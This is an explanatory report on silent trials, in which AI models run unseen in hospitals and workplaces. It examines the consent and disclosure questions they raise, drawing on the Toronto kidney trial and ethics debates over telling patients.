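# Disclosure and consent when AI systems silently observe workplaces and clinics

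## How an AI system observes live work without acting

In silent observation, an AI system receives the same information as staff during real work, computes what it would have predicted or done, and stores the result in a file that nobody on the shift can open. Hospitals use this method to test warning tools, car makers to test driving software, and companies to collect examples of how skilled employees do their jobs. Its main advantage is safety, because a wrong prediction cannot mislead staff who never see it. But the people in the room may have no sign that a system is recording them, which raises the questions of whether they must be told and whether they may refuse.

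Engineers call this arrangement shadow mode, and in medicine it is usually called a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) defines a silent trial as building an AI system into a hospital's working systems "without affecting patient care". Hospitals run these trials in very different ways, and no formal guidelines exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who leads the project behind that finding, wants silent trials to be mandatory before a clinic adopts an AI tool, which would mean that the trials include far more patients.

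### Where the term comes from

The method began as a way to launch software. Before opening its chat service to 70 million users, Facebook (2008) ran what it called a "dark launch", in which ordinary Facebook pages connected to the new chat servers, checked which friends were online and simulated sending messages without changing anything on the screen. This tested whether the servers could handle the load and involved no predictions to check.

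Machine-learning engineers adopted "shadow deployment" from software engineering, according to *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), which describes it as usually the first step in deploying a model. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) used a shadow stage to compare a new model with the running one, to persuade product managers, and to drop ideas that would have failed later.

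Tesla applied the phrase "shadow mode" to cars in October 2016. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that every new Tesla would carry self-driving hardware, which would run in shadow mode and log when it might have avoided or caused an accident had it been in command. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a similar demonstration in air traffic control, in which control centres process all the live radar and flight-plan data without directly affecting air traffic.

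### At the triage desk

The rest of this report uses an invented example from an emergency department, where a triage nurse decides how urgently each arriving patient needs care. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (an immediate threat to life) to 5 (a minor complaint). Suppose a hospital silently runs a newly acquired model that proposes a level for each patient.

1. Engineers connect the model to the live feed from the desk: age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure, and the note that the nurse types.
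2. The model computes a proposed level. A man of 61 arrives with what he calls indigestion, and the model's answer is 2.
3. The system logs that answer with the time and a code for the visit, and shows it to nobody. The nurse gives the man a 3.
4. Later an analyst sets the model's answer beside the nurse's, or beside what happened to the man, who turned out to be having a heart attack.
5. The analyst reports how often the model was wrong, or engineers use the log to retrain it.

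The first three steps take considerable technical work. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit, where a model uses data from the bedside monitors to estimate each patient's risk of sudden decline. Before the data reaches the model, software has to fill gaps in the signals, drop duplicates, and merge readings when two devices measure the same heart rate. The model's estimate then goes into a database with a timestamp and a device number.

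Step four is harder than it seems, because neither agreement with the nurse nor the later outcome reliably shows whether the model was right. Nurses disagree with one another, and a model that matches a nurse may share her mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* notes that the index leaves room for individual interpretation. The outcome is unreliable because treatment can change it. Suppose the nurse had also suspected the man's heart and sent him straight through, and the doctors had prevented the attack. The log would then show a predicted crisis and a patient who went home, so a correct prediction would look wrong.

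Tonekaboni and colleagues had this problem with their own model, because some of its apparent false alarms may have been emergencies that staff caught in time. So they planned to bring in medical trainees who would have no responsibility for treatment while they took part. Each trainee would walk to the bed, scan a code, record a personal estimate of the risk, and only then uncover the model's estimate and correct it. This design shows the model's output to some clinicians, but never to those treating the patient.

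Shadow mode also cannot measure how people would respond to a prediction, because they never see it. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* makes this point about recommendation systems, and it applies to triage as well. The hospital could learn how often its model was right, but not whether nurses would act on its predictions.

The method is simpler when the outcome is clear. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022, while the agency kept allocating rental assistance by its existing process. By the following August, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. Only 12 people on the list had received rental assistance, and by the researchers' count the model would have brought help to 17 people whom the existing process missed. These results are good evidence for the model. They also give a measure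 of the harm done by staying silent, since nobody acted on the list for a year.

### Testing a model, or learning from the people

Each row of the triage log holds the patient's details, the model's proposed level, the nurse's level, and the outcome. A hospital testing a finished model compares the model's level with the nurse's level or the outcome to calculate an error rate. It can then delete the rows without changing the model.

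When the system learns from the same row, training software treats the patient's details as the question and the nurse's level as the correct answer, and adjusts the model until it gives the nurse's answer. Over many thousands of rows, the model learns distinctions that no nurse wrote down, such as which quiet patients are in more danger than the loud ones. The nurse's skill is then part of a product that the hospital can run when she is off duty, and a vendor that holds the model could sell it to a hospital where she has never worked.

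*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) defines this process, expertise capture, as the absorption of workers' judgement into AI resources that an organisation controls. Its clearest evidence comes from a company that gave more than 5,000 customer support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of their successful colleagues. The company could then share what its best workers knew how to say with anyone, and productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices.

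A refusal also stays useful for longer when the AI system is being tested than when it is learning from the recordings. If a nurse objects halfway through a test, the hospital can remove her rows and recalculate. If the model has already trained on them, it has no separate rows to delete, and Ekelhart and colleagues judge that current methods for making a model "unlearn" one person's contribution are not a realistic substitute for deletion. They give the example of a rule that logs be kept for only ninety days, which does little about a model that engineers tuned on those logs in week two. So when the recordings are for learning, people need the chance to refuse before the recording starts, or at least before the training does.

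The hospital also has a claim. It pays for the shift, supplies the equipment and brings in the patients, and colleagues helped form the nurse's judgement. Ekelhart and colleagues accept that these contributions rule out any simple claim of individual ownership. That weakens a nurse's case for owning part of the model, but it has little bearing on whether she should know that the model is learning from her. It is less clear how workers would decide whether to provide their expertise. According to *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), much of the research in this area builds systems that capture expertise, and only a few studies look at how workers make that choice.

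In practice, these purposes overlap. Tesla wanted shadow mode to show regulators that its system was safe, and also planned to calibrate the system on millions of miles of real driving. The Toronto trainees' corrections show how well the model performs and provide material for refining it. What a model learns depends on which column of the data is treated as the correct answer. Retraining on outcomes draws mainly on the patients' records, while retraining on triage levels draws on the nurses' skill, and nobody at the desk would notice a switch from one to the other.

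Staff monitoring differs from silent observation because the employer records work in order to judge the person who did it. Silent observation is used to test the model or to train it on the nurse's decisions, and neither purpose requires assessing how good she is at her job. But if the rows in the log carry a login, a manager can still sort them by name and see who disagreed with the model most often, or whose patients fared worst. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a real study similar to the invented one, collected predictions from triage nurses in New York. Its data distinguished 574 separate nurses, though it published accuracy figures only for the whole group. A rule about how the log may be used separates silent observation from staff monitoring, and an employer can change that rule after the recording is over.

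### Who is in view

AI systems observe bystanders as well as patients and staff, though bystanders are easier to forget. They include a daughter whose description of her father's chest pain the nurse types into the note, a customer on a support call, and a driver whose car is picked up by the sensors of a Tesla in the next lane. Bystanders usually have no contract with the organisation and no file that would let it contact them, so the normal ways of telling people they are being observed tend to miss them.

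A silent trial can leave even patients out of its count of participants. Tonekaboni and colleagues expected their evaluators to assess up to 1,200 patients over six months, and every signal the model used came from a patient's body. Yet they wrote in their ethics statement that "No patients were included in this silent trial stage", because the ethics committee had waived consent. The trainees, by contrast, volunteered after an information meeting and received compensation.

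### Telling people and asking them

Disclosure means telling people that a system is observing them, what it records and why. The triage hospital could do this by sending every nurse a memo. If it did nothing more, the nurses would be informed, but nobody would have asked for their agreement and they would have no way to opt out.

General notice is disclosure to everyone at once, by poster, policy or website. *Notification*, a chapter by O'Rourke, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues in an American textbook on clinical trials, gives the example of a poster that reads "We do research here." A hospital with this poster at its entrance would be giving general notice, but the poster would not mention the triage model, and a patient who arrived unconscious would not read it.

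Under an opt-out, the system observes everyone who does not object. The hospital might put a form on its website that removes a patient's visits from the log, tell nobody about the form, and truthfully report that it offers an opt-out. Notice can also come without an opt-out. For *Availability of Oral Emergency Contraception in German Community Pharmacies*, a study with no AI in it, researchers wrote to pharmacies about six months ahead to say that test calls would come between August and October 2021. Students then phoned as mystery callers. The pharmacies had no opt-out, and an ethics committee had waived the requirement for their consent, though the student callers gave written consent.

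Consent is a person's free and informed agreement, which they can refuse without penalty. The EU regulation on clinical trials, as quoted in *Decentralized Clinical Trials*, requires a voluntary expression of willingness from someone who already knows everything relevant to the decision. Failing to object does not meet that requirement. Consent requires disclosure to the person who gives it, and it covers only that person. For example, twelve nurses could sign consent forms while nobody tells the patients whose symptoms fill the log.

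A waiver of consent is permission from an ethics committee, the body that reviews research on people, to do research without asking them. Committees usually require that the risk be minimal. People may still have to be told about the research even if they aren't asked for consent. O'Rourke and colleagues describe an American trial of infection control in intensive care in which the committee waived consent but required a notice in every patient's room. They also report a proposal from leaders in the field that researchers should inform people by default even when a waiver applies. They weigh this against the staff time it would take and the risk that people who know about a study will behave differently and spoil it.

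The review *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* finds that patients and ethics committees tend to accept simplified consent in low-risk research if it comes with a clear opt-out. Notice without a choice raises concerns about understanding, voluntariness and trust. These findings come from clinical trials in general, many of which alter treatment, so they may overstate the unease that a silent model would cause.

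### Four questions for any case

Because these arrangements combine so freely, a bare statement that people "knew" or "agreed" settles little. Four questions get further:

- What did the system record?
- What did its operators tell the people it observed?
- Could those people refuse?
- What did the operators use the recordings for?

In the New York study, Nover and colleagues recorded each triage nurse's yes-or-no guess about whether the patient would need admission, alongside the usual triage data and notes, at six emergency departments in September and October 2024. The nurses learned of the study from a practice alert; the published methods don't mention any notice to patients. The triage software required the guess, so nurses could not decline, although about one visit in eight had no recorded guess. The researchers used the remaining 46,912 visits to compare the nurses with a model trained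 on earlier records. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time, and the model was right 85.4% of the time when a predicted admission chance of at least 30% counted as a yes. The researchers did not test the model inside the live triage system or track whether the extra question changed how the nurses worked.

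## A silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto

In 2020 the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, whose intensive care model was described earlier, silently tested a different model on infants with hydronephrosis, a condition in which one or both kidneys swell because urine does not drain properly. A minority of these children need surgery to relieve the obstruction (54 of 294 patients in the hospital's earlier data). Doctors usually follow these children with an ultrasound every three to six months for several years. Some also have a test called a diuretic renogram, which can involve a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter.

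In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe an attempt to shorten this process. Their model uses two ultrasound images of a kidney, taken from different angles, to estimate the probability that the child will need surgery. If it worked, some children could avoid the invasive tests and others could have their operation sooner.

### Who saw what

From August to December 2020, the clinical team assessed and treated children as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the ultrasound images from each visit and recorded its predictions, which the clinical team could not see. The researchers later added details about each patient and the clinicians' decision on whether to operate.

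The clinicians knew about the project and discussed the tool in team meetings. They thought it could help them identify children at risk of needing surgery. Their decisions also determined what counted as a correct answer, because the researchers classed a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that whether a child has an operation depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. So the log recorded how Toronto's surgeons make decisions as well as the state of children's kidneys, and a model trained on it would learn some of both.

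### From 0.90 to 0.50

The researchers' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that guesses at random gets about 0.5.

To use the model, a clinic also needs a cut-off score above which the model flags a kidney. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag. The researchers aimed for 90% sensitivity because they considered it particularly harmful to miss a child who needs surgery.

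| Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent dataset (150 patients) | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent dataset, after the file format was corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent dataset (202 patients), after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The last two rows come from a version of the model that also uses the child's age and the side of the kidney. A version that uses only the images did about as well.

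In the first silent dataset, the model flagged every kidney. The dataset held 523 scans, with each kidney counted once per visit, and 387 of the flags were false alarms. These results would fit a model that gave nearly every scan the same high score.

If the clinic had been using the tool, staff would probably have noticed that it flagged everyone. A smaller fault, such as a fall to 0.75, would have been much harder to spot during a busy clinic, and some children might have had unnecessary tests before anyone noticed. The silent trial kept the tool's useless predictions away from the people treating the children, whereas silence in the homelessness study described earlier meant that nobody acted on predictions that could have helped.

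### Why the original test missed the fault

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, up from 36%). But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51, and blanking out one of those two inputs brought it to 0.57 at best.

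The main cause was the file format. The original scans were JPEGs, which save space by discarding fine detail, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep every pixel. Preparing the new files the same way as the old ones did not help. When the researchers also saved them as JPEGs and reopened them, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

The original test could not have revealed this problem, because its scans were a random fifth of the same collection that supplied the training scans, so they were JPEGs too. Old scans saved as PNG files would probably have exposed the fault without new patients, but someone would have had to think of trying that. The silent trial exposed it before anyone suspected it. Kwong and colleagues list other ways a working clinic can differ from stored data, including late or missing data and changes in the usual treatment. This is a strong argument for running silent trials, and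 it holds whether or not the hospital tells the families.

Although the AUROC recovered after the correction, the model still flagged about two-thirds of the unobstructed kidneys in the first silent dataset. The researchers had found the correction by trying changes on that same dataset, so they needed other patients to confirm that it worked. They retrained the model on the original scans and the first silent dataset, then tested it on 711 scans from the second silent dataset. The AUROC remained high at 0.91, but at the chosen cut-off only about one in five flagged scans came from an obstructed kidney.

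The researchers collected the first 150 patients' scans to test a model, then used them to train its successor. After that, deleting a child's scans would no longer have undone their use, as with the triage nurse's rows.

### What the questionnaire asked

Kwong and colleagues also gave families a questionnaire after clinic visits, partly to explore whether they would be open to consenting to an AI tool in their child's care. Of the 44 respondents, 34 ranked knowing whether the child would need surgery, the question the model was meant to answer, as their top priority. Thirty (68%) supported the use of AI in their care. Those who did not support it worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they did not know enough about AI.

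This is weak evidence of what families in general wanted. Even if the 44 respondents were a random sample, support among all families could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 80%. Kwong and colleagues do not report how many families received the questionnaire but did not return it, so the respondents may not have been typical. They acknowledge that the questionnaire had not been validated, meaning nobody had checked that its questions measure what they are supposed to measure.

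More importantly for consent, the families were giving their views on AI as part of treatment. A parent who wants a doctor to make the decisions might not object to a silent test, because the doctor still makes them. Another parent might welcome a working tool but object to researchers using their child's scans to build it without asking. The families' answers therefore don't show that the 68% consented to the silent trial or that the other 32% refused to take part.

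### Approval without written consent

According to the article's ethics statement, the hospital reviewed and approved the research, and neither national law nor the hospital's own requirements called for written consent from the children's guardians. Kwong and colleagues do not identify the rule that applied. They also do not say whether an ethics committee formally waived consent, as one did for patients in the intensive care trial, or whether the hospital considered consent unnecessary for another reason.

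The article does not mention any poster, letter or conversation telling families that a model was analysing the scans, and it describes no opt-out. Families may still have received a general notice about research at the hospital, a detail that articles like this one often leave out. The article also does not make clear whether parents who filled in the questionnaire learned about the silent trial. For the clinicians, it describes discussions of the tool but no consent procedure.

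A workshop on the hospital's intensive care model discussed rules that might have applied to the silent trial. *Machine MD* (Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary of Canadian research policy by Audrey Ferron Parayre, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa. According to this summary, researchers need patients' explicit consent unless the study would not harm their care, poses minimal risk and would suffer if researchers had to ask for it. Ferron Parayre thought researchers should obtain consent before studying the intensive care model in use, because its scores would then influence treatment. The kidney predictions influenced nobody's treatment, which is the basis for arguing that an unseen prediction needs no consent.

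If the hospital did rely on this policy, the third condition would have been the hardest to meet. The researchers could evidently reach families, since they gave them a questionnaire after their visits. But asking for consent could have damaged the research if many families had declined or never replied. The second silent dataset had only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls, and the model flagged all six. That is very little evidence about how well the model works for girls, and a few refusals could have left none.

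Telling families without asking for their agreement would have avoided that problem. It probably would not have distorted the data either, because an infant's kidney looks the same on an ultrasound whether or not the parents know about the model. In *Data Procurement and Consent*, Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady (2023) similarly suggest that where an ethics committee has waived consent for AI development, researchers could encourage openness about data use across the whole hospital. Some parents would miss a general notice like this, but it would take little effort.

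Privacy is the remaining risk when nobody acts on a prediction. At the workshop, the privacy lawyer Pierre-Luc Déziel saw no obvious concern with the intensive care model, which uses data the hospital already collects and keeps it there. Much of that reasoning also applies to the kidney model, whose software saves its results on the local computer and sends nothing over the internet. Déziel did point out a tension between privacy law, which limits the use of health information to what is necessary, and AI models, which usually improve with more data. Nunnelley and colleagues also record a discussion of attacks that try to recover personal information from a trained model. Déziel considered such attacks too difficult to justify a ban on sharing the intensive care model. They are still a possible risk for families whose scans were used to train the kidney model, even after the silent trial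 ends.

### A research ethics framework in three stages

The kidney trial was part of a wider approach at the hospital. McCradden, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, divide the path from an idea to a working medical tool into three stages:

1. Researchers explore existing data and develop a model.
2. They evaluate the model silently on current patients.
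3. They test it in care, where clinicians can see and use its predictions.

For the kidney model, the original scans belonged to the first stage and the two silent datasets to the second. Melissa McCradden, Lauren Erdman and Anna Goldenberg co-wrote the framework and also worked on the kidney trial. The trial ran in 2020, the same year McCradden and others outlined the approach, and the framework appeared in January 2022.

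The framework gives each stage its own ethical justification and adapts the usual oversight of medical research to AI. The third stage relies on equipoise, the principle that researchers may test a treatment on people only when there is real uncertainty whether it is better than the alternative. A model that flags every kidney could not meet that standard, and researchers can use the silent stage to stop it before it affects anyone's care.

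Treating a silent trial as research does not settle whether patients must agree to it. The Toronto hospital reviewed the kidney trial as research and still required no written consent. But without review, a hospital or company could run a silent test with no committee to decide whether it must ask patients or should post a notice in the waiting room.

Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022), in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, doubt that existing committees can easily take on this work. They praise the framework's second and third stages, but point out that only publicly funded research requires ethics review, while private money pays for most medical AI development. They also quote the framework's acknowledgement that many medical technologies are validated "without research ethics oversight". McCradden and colleagues rely partly on the first stage's data access rules to deal with this, but Levi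 and colleagues reply that such rules are not yet standard practice.

Levi and colleagues also object that American rules tell committees to set aside the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. They give the example of an organisation that replaces expert judgement with a cheaper algorithm originally meant to support the experts. In a silent trial, a committee could correctly find that a model poses little risk to infants without considering how it might later affect the surgeons whose decisions trained it.

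Levi and colleagues suggest a separate review of risks to society, a process they had already introduced at Stanford University. Researchers there must describe those risks and how they will reduce them before a large AI institute releases their grant money. This could bring staff concerns into the discussion, but it covers only projects that depend on the institute's funding.

### Practice at other hospitals

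Hospitals elsewhere have run many silent trials but agree little on what to report. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published in *Nature Health*, covers studies from 2015 to 2025. Of 891 articles found in three databases, 75 met the review's criteria. Most of the 75 reported technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians at the site found to be true, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely.

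Tikhomirov told Adelaide University that some trials used measures with no clinical value, while others reported "the bare minimum". By those standards, the Toronto trial was unusually informative. Its researchers published the failure along with the correction, compared results across patient groups, and asked families for their views.

The review also found relatively little discussion of how researchers involved patients and staff. Its summary gives no count of trials that obtained ethics approval, asked for consent or told patients, so it is hard to know whether Toronto's handling of consent was typical. The lack of discussion does not prove that most trials kept patients uninformed, because an article can leave out a notice that a hospital gave.

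*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) advises researchers in the United States that silent studies typically qualify for expedited review, which does not need a meeting of the full ethics committee. The committee must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device, which would bring further oversight. The guide also treats checks for bias across groups of patients as a core requirement at this stage. These checks need data from enough people in each group, which gives researchers a reason to prefer a waiver of consent to individual permission.

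Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is developing more detailed guidance for silent trials. McCradden leads the international group, which includes several people who worked on the kidney trial. In their 2025 commentary introducing the project, McCradden and colleagues list data security, fairness at each hospital and patient engagement among the things a silent trial can address, and they consider fairness checks and engagement underused. But a hospital could engage patients by asking a panel of parents to help design a tool, and still not tell the families in its waiting room that the tool is analysing their children's scans.

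## The dispute over telling patients

Medical ethicists have mostly debated disclosure for AI tools already in clinical use, whose advice doctors read before choosing a treatment. Perni, Lehmann and Bitterman (2023) extended the debate to research, arguing in *Nature Medicine* that researchers should at least tell patients when an AI trial uses their data and may affect clinical decisions. Ethics committees class many of these trials as minimal risk and waive consent, so an experimental system may influence the treatment of patients who have never heard of the trial.

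The protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial at four South Korean hospitals in which software predicts cardiac arrest in ward patients and gives staff recommendations, which they may ignore. The ethics committees at all four hospitals waived consent. The researchers argued that patients would still receive standard care, and that asking every inpatient for consent was not feasible and might introduce selection bias. Perni and colleagues accept that many AI trials will qualify for a waiver, but want researchers to tell patients anyway.

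### Whether the proposal covers silent trials

The word "silent" can mislead. AIM, a Boston research programme, summarises the paper in *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, which describes AI as silent when patients do not know about it, even if their doctors are acting on its advice. In the Toronto kidney trial, the doctors could not see the predictions either. A trial like that should not affect clinical decisions, so the proposal as worded does not seem to cover it.

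Most of the reasons behind the proposal also don't apply to a silent model. Perni and colleagues worry that nobody yet knows how doctors will respond to AI advice, that the models are hard to interpret, and that their data have limitations. These problems can harm a patient's treatment only if someone acts on the output. Perni and colleagues also want patients to keep the right to determine who or what makes decisions about their care, but a silent model doesn't make any of those decisions.

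One of their reasons, that AI trials should meet the same standards as other research on people, does apply to silent trials, because those standards don't depend only on whether treatment changes. A researcher who studies old medical records doesn't change anyone's care but usually still needs a committee's approval. This supports reviewing a silent trial as research, but it doesn't show that the hospital must tell the patients.

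Later proposals also fail to address silent models. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, start from an American legal test that requires doctors to disclose whatever is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a service, but a silent model offers no service to accept. They cite a survey in which 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to know about AI used in their care, but that question does not cover a model with no part in their care. They also cite a more relevant figure, that only a third of adults trusted health systems to use AI responsibly.

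*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a proposal for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, also ties disclosure to an AI agent's involvement in a diagnosis or triage decision, but its practical advice would suit a silent trial too. It recommends a spoken sentence from a health worker, or a standard statement in the local language, over a long form that patients cannot follow.

### The argument from no effect

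The case for running a silent model without asking patients has three premises:

1. A prediction that no one treating the patient sees cannot change the patient's care.
2. What cannot change care cannot harm the patient.
3. What cannot harm the patient does not need the patient's permission.

Ethics committees tend to argue that the risk is minimal, which is easier to defend than saying there is none. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that the committee for the Toronto intensive care trial waived consent partly because the trial did not alter standard care and so posed minimal risk, and partly because the unit lacked the research resources to ask each patient.

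The first premise is true by definition as long as a trial stays silent, but trials differ in how much they let staff see. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a "silent deployment" at Singapore General Hospital, in a clinic that prepares patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual, then asked the chatbot their questions and recorded whether its recommendations matched those they had reached with a senior doctor. The hospital's research office classed the study as quality assessment and decided it needed no ethics approval.

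This order protects the original decision from the chatbot's influence. But if a nurse in a preoperative clinic learned from the chatbot that she had overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, she could still change the plan before the operation, and she should.

The Toronto trainees, who see the intensive care scores at the bedside, pose a similar problem because they work in the same unit as the treating team. They can also read one another's comments on a patient. A single worried remark to a colleague could pass a score to the people giving treatment. A committee can check the first premise by asking who can open the log and when.

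The second premise is weaker, because bad treatment is only one way to harm a patient. A silent system may copy records to a new place, and it always creates new information. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, on AI for suicide prevention, points out that such models monitor highly sensitive material, including psychiatry notes. The resulting score may describe something the patient has told nobody. If the score leaks, the patient loses privacy whether or not it was right.

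The size of that risk depends on where the data goes. At the workshop on the Toronto intensive care model, one group considered the privacy risk very low because the tool runs inside a single hospital with strict protections. The same group thought outsiders such as insurance companies might be especially keen to get the data, according to Nunnelley and colleagues.

Commercial use of the data can harm patients later. Pierre-Luc Déziel's reassuring view of the Toronto model depended on the hospital storing the data locally and using it only for purposes related to care. A vendor that takes a log away to build products changes both conditions, and those products may not serve the people whose records went into them. One workshop participant mentioned a tool that advises when to discharge patients and also considers cost. If a woman's records help to train such a tool during a silent trial,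 her care is unaffected at the time, but the tool's advice might lead the hospital to discharge her too early on her next admission.

So the second premise is nearly true when a hospital tests a finished model on its own computers and then deletes the log. It is much harder to believe once the log has left the hospital or been used to train a product.

The third premise fails if a person can be wronged without being harmed. If a hospital clerk reads a stranger's file out of curiosity, tells nobody and forgets it by evening, the patient has lost nothing she could point to, yet most people would say the clerk wronged her. Ferron Parayre similarly told the workshop that informed consent in treatment matters because it protects dignity and autonomy.

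A defender of silent trials can reply that the clerk had no good reason to look. Hospitals routinely use records to check bills and count infections, and few patients would feel wronged by that. Testing a triage model is more like counting infections than like snooping. The reply is good for testing but weaker for training, where a patient might well object to the purpose, for example because she distrusts the company whose product she would be helping to build. A hospital that tells nobody cannot find out which patients object.

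Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that a hospital does not need patients' permission. It can still owe them an explanation, as it does when it moves a clinic to another building. A notice without an opt-out also avoids the missing data and most of the staff time that make consent difficult. The argument from no effect is therefore almost no reason to leave patients uninformed, though it is a fair reason not to seek their consent, at least when the hospital is only testing a model.

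### A correct warning that nobody saw

An unseen prediction cannot help a patient, even if it is harmless. In the invented emergency department, a man mistook his heart attack for indigestion, and the nurse underestimated how serious it was. While he waited, the hospital's computer stored a correct warning that the staff did not see.

The hospital probably did not owe him that warning early in a trial. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, compare a medical model to a drug, which helps nobody until doctors know the right dose and who should take it. A risk score likewise needs a tested cut-off and staff who know what to do when a patient's score crosses it. They cite systematic reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools that reached clinical trials showed no advantage over standard care. The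 Toronto kidney model at first flagged every kidney, so even its correct flags were useless as warnings.

Passing on every flag would also do harm. Anna Goldenberg, one of the developers of the Toronto intensive care model, told the workshop that the unit has about 100 cardiac arrests a year. Checking 30 beds every five minutes means about 3.2 million checks a year, which she estimated would produce some 30,000 false alarms. A model that was wrong in only 1% of its checks would therefore raise more than 80 false alarms a day, against about two real arrests a week, and staff would soon stop paying attention to the alarms. Partly because of this, the team widened the model's purpose from cardiac arrest to deterioration in general.

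The case for telling patients grows stronger if evidence shows that the model works. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* suggests that if AI can predict suicide reliably, the law or professional standards might treat the risk as foreseeable, which normally calls for action, from a safety check to a formal assessment. Nobody knows at the start of a silent trial whether the model is reliable. Six months later, the analyst may have good evidence that it catches heart attacks that nurses miss, and the hospital then needs a reason for each further week of silence.

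The closest existing debate is about hold-out sets, which Liley (2024) examines. Successful treatment makes correct warnings look wrong, as in the triage example, so a model retrained on the resulting records may underestimate the danger. One remedy is to leave some patients, the hold-out set, without scores so that engineers can retrain the model on data its scores haven't influenced. Those patients go without a tool that the hospital already uses for others, which is harder to justify than withholding an untested one. All patients in a silent trial that continues after the model has been shown to work are in much the same position.

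What the team owes a patient depends on what somebody knew and when. If an analyst first opens the log in March and finds the man's visit from January, the log can no longer help him. The hospital owes him an honest account and a review of the case, as it would anyone whose triage went wrong. The nurse's decision needs that review whether or not a model scored the case differently. The law professor Vanessa Gruben told the workshop that a health professional might be liable for disregarding an accurate assessment. The nurse never saw the model's score, so she could not have disregarded it, and any complaint about the score would have to concern the people who ran the trial.

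A person who sees the flag in time to act has a heavier duty. The Toronto trainee's bedside routine does not include calling the treating team, but the trainee has clinical training and is standing beside the child. If the child looks ill, the trainee should speak up regardless of the study design, as any visiting clinician would. The case for speaking up is much weaker if only the score is alarming, because the study is testing whether the score means anything.

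With slower illnesses, even a late look at the log can help. A kidney model might flag an infant just discharged from follow-up, and a researcher who notices the flag a month later could still ask a doctor to look at the scan again.

A protocol can settle much of this before the first patient arrives. It can keep the log closed until each visit is over, so that no engineer sees a warning and has to let it pass. It can instruct anyone at the bedside to report what they observe in the patient, and to mark that row in the log so that the analyst knows someone spoke up. Where a late warning would still be useful, a doctor can review flagged cases on a fixed schedule. The hospital can also appoint an independent committee, as drug trials do, to review results that the treating doctors cannot see, with the power to stop the trial early. Without such a committee, keeping the log closed starts to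 look like a way to avoid inconvenient findings.

Disclosure could have corrected a mistaken belief, though it would not have got the man to a doctor any sooner. Some workshop participants observed that parents expect monitors around a child in intensive care. People naturally assume that somebody responds when a monitor detects trouble, and a notice that "AI is monitoring patients in this unit" would encourage the same assumption about a silent model. An honest notice would add that the staff treating the patient cannot see the model's results.

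It would also let a patient or relative ask afterwards what the model had predicted. Hospitals should decide in advance how to answer, because not everyone will want to know. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* finds no clear consensus among patients on whether they would want this kind of information about themselves.

### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

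The philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejects the common view that clinicians must tell patients when they use medical AI. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), Hatherley answers four arguments for disclosure. The article covers whether it is wrong for clinicians not to tell patients, and leaves aside whether telling them would be wise. It is limited to tools that inform a clinician's judgement and are "locked", meaning they no longer learn from new data.

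One argument for telling patients is that medical AI is risky. Attackers might feed it false data, and it may fail in a new hospital or work less well for some ethnic groups. Hatherley thinks the threat to patients from such attacks is exaggerated, and argues that hospitals should deal with the other risks by fixing an unreliable tool, limiting its role or not using it. Asking patients to accept those risks, in Hatherley's view, shifts responsibility away from hospitals, regulators and developers. Hatherley also sees a double standard in requiring clinicians to disclose an algorithm's bias but not their own.

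This reply is even stronger for a silent model, because its mistakes do not affect anyone's treatment. But Hatherley's list of ways to make AI safe enough includes silent testing. The patients who need no warning about a finished tool therefore benefit from an earlier test on other patients, and the article does not discuss what those other patients should have been told.

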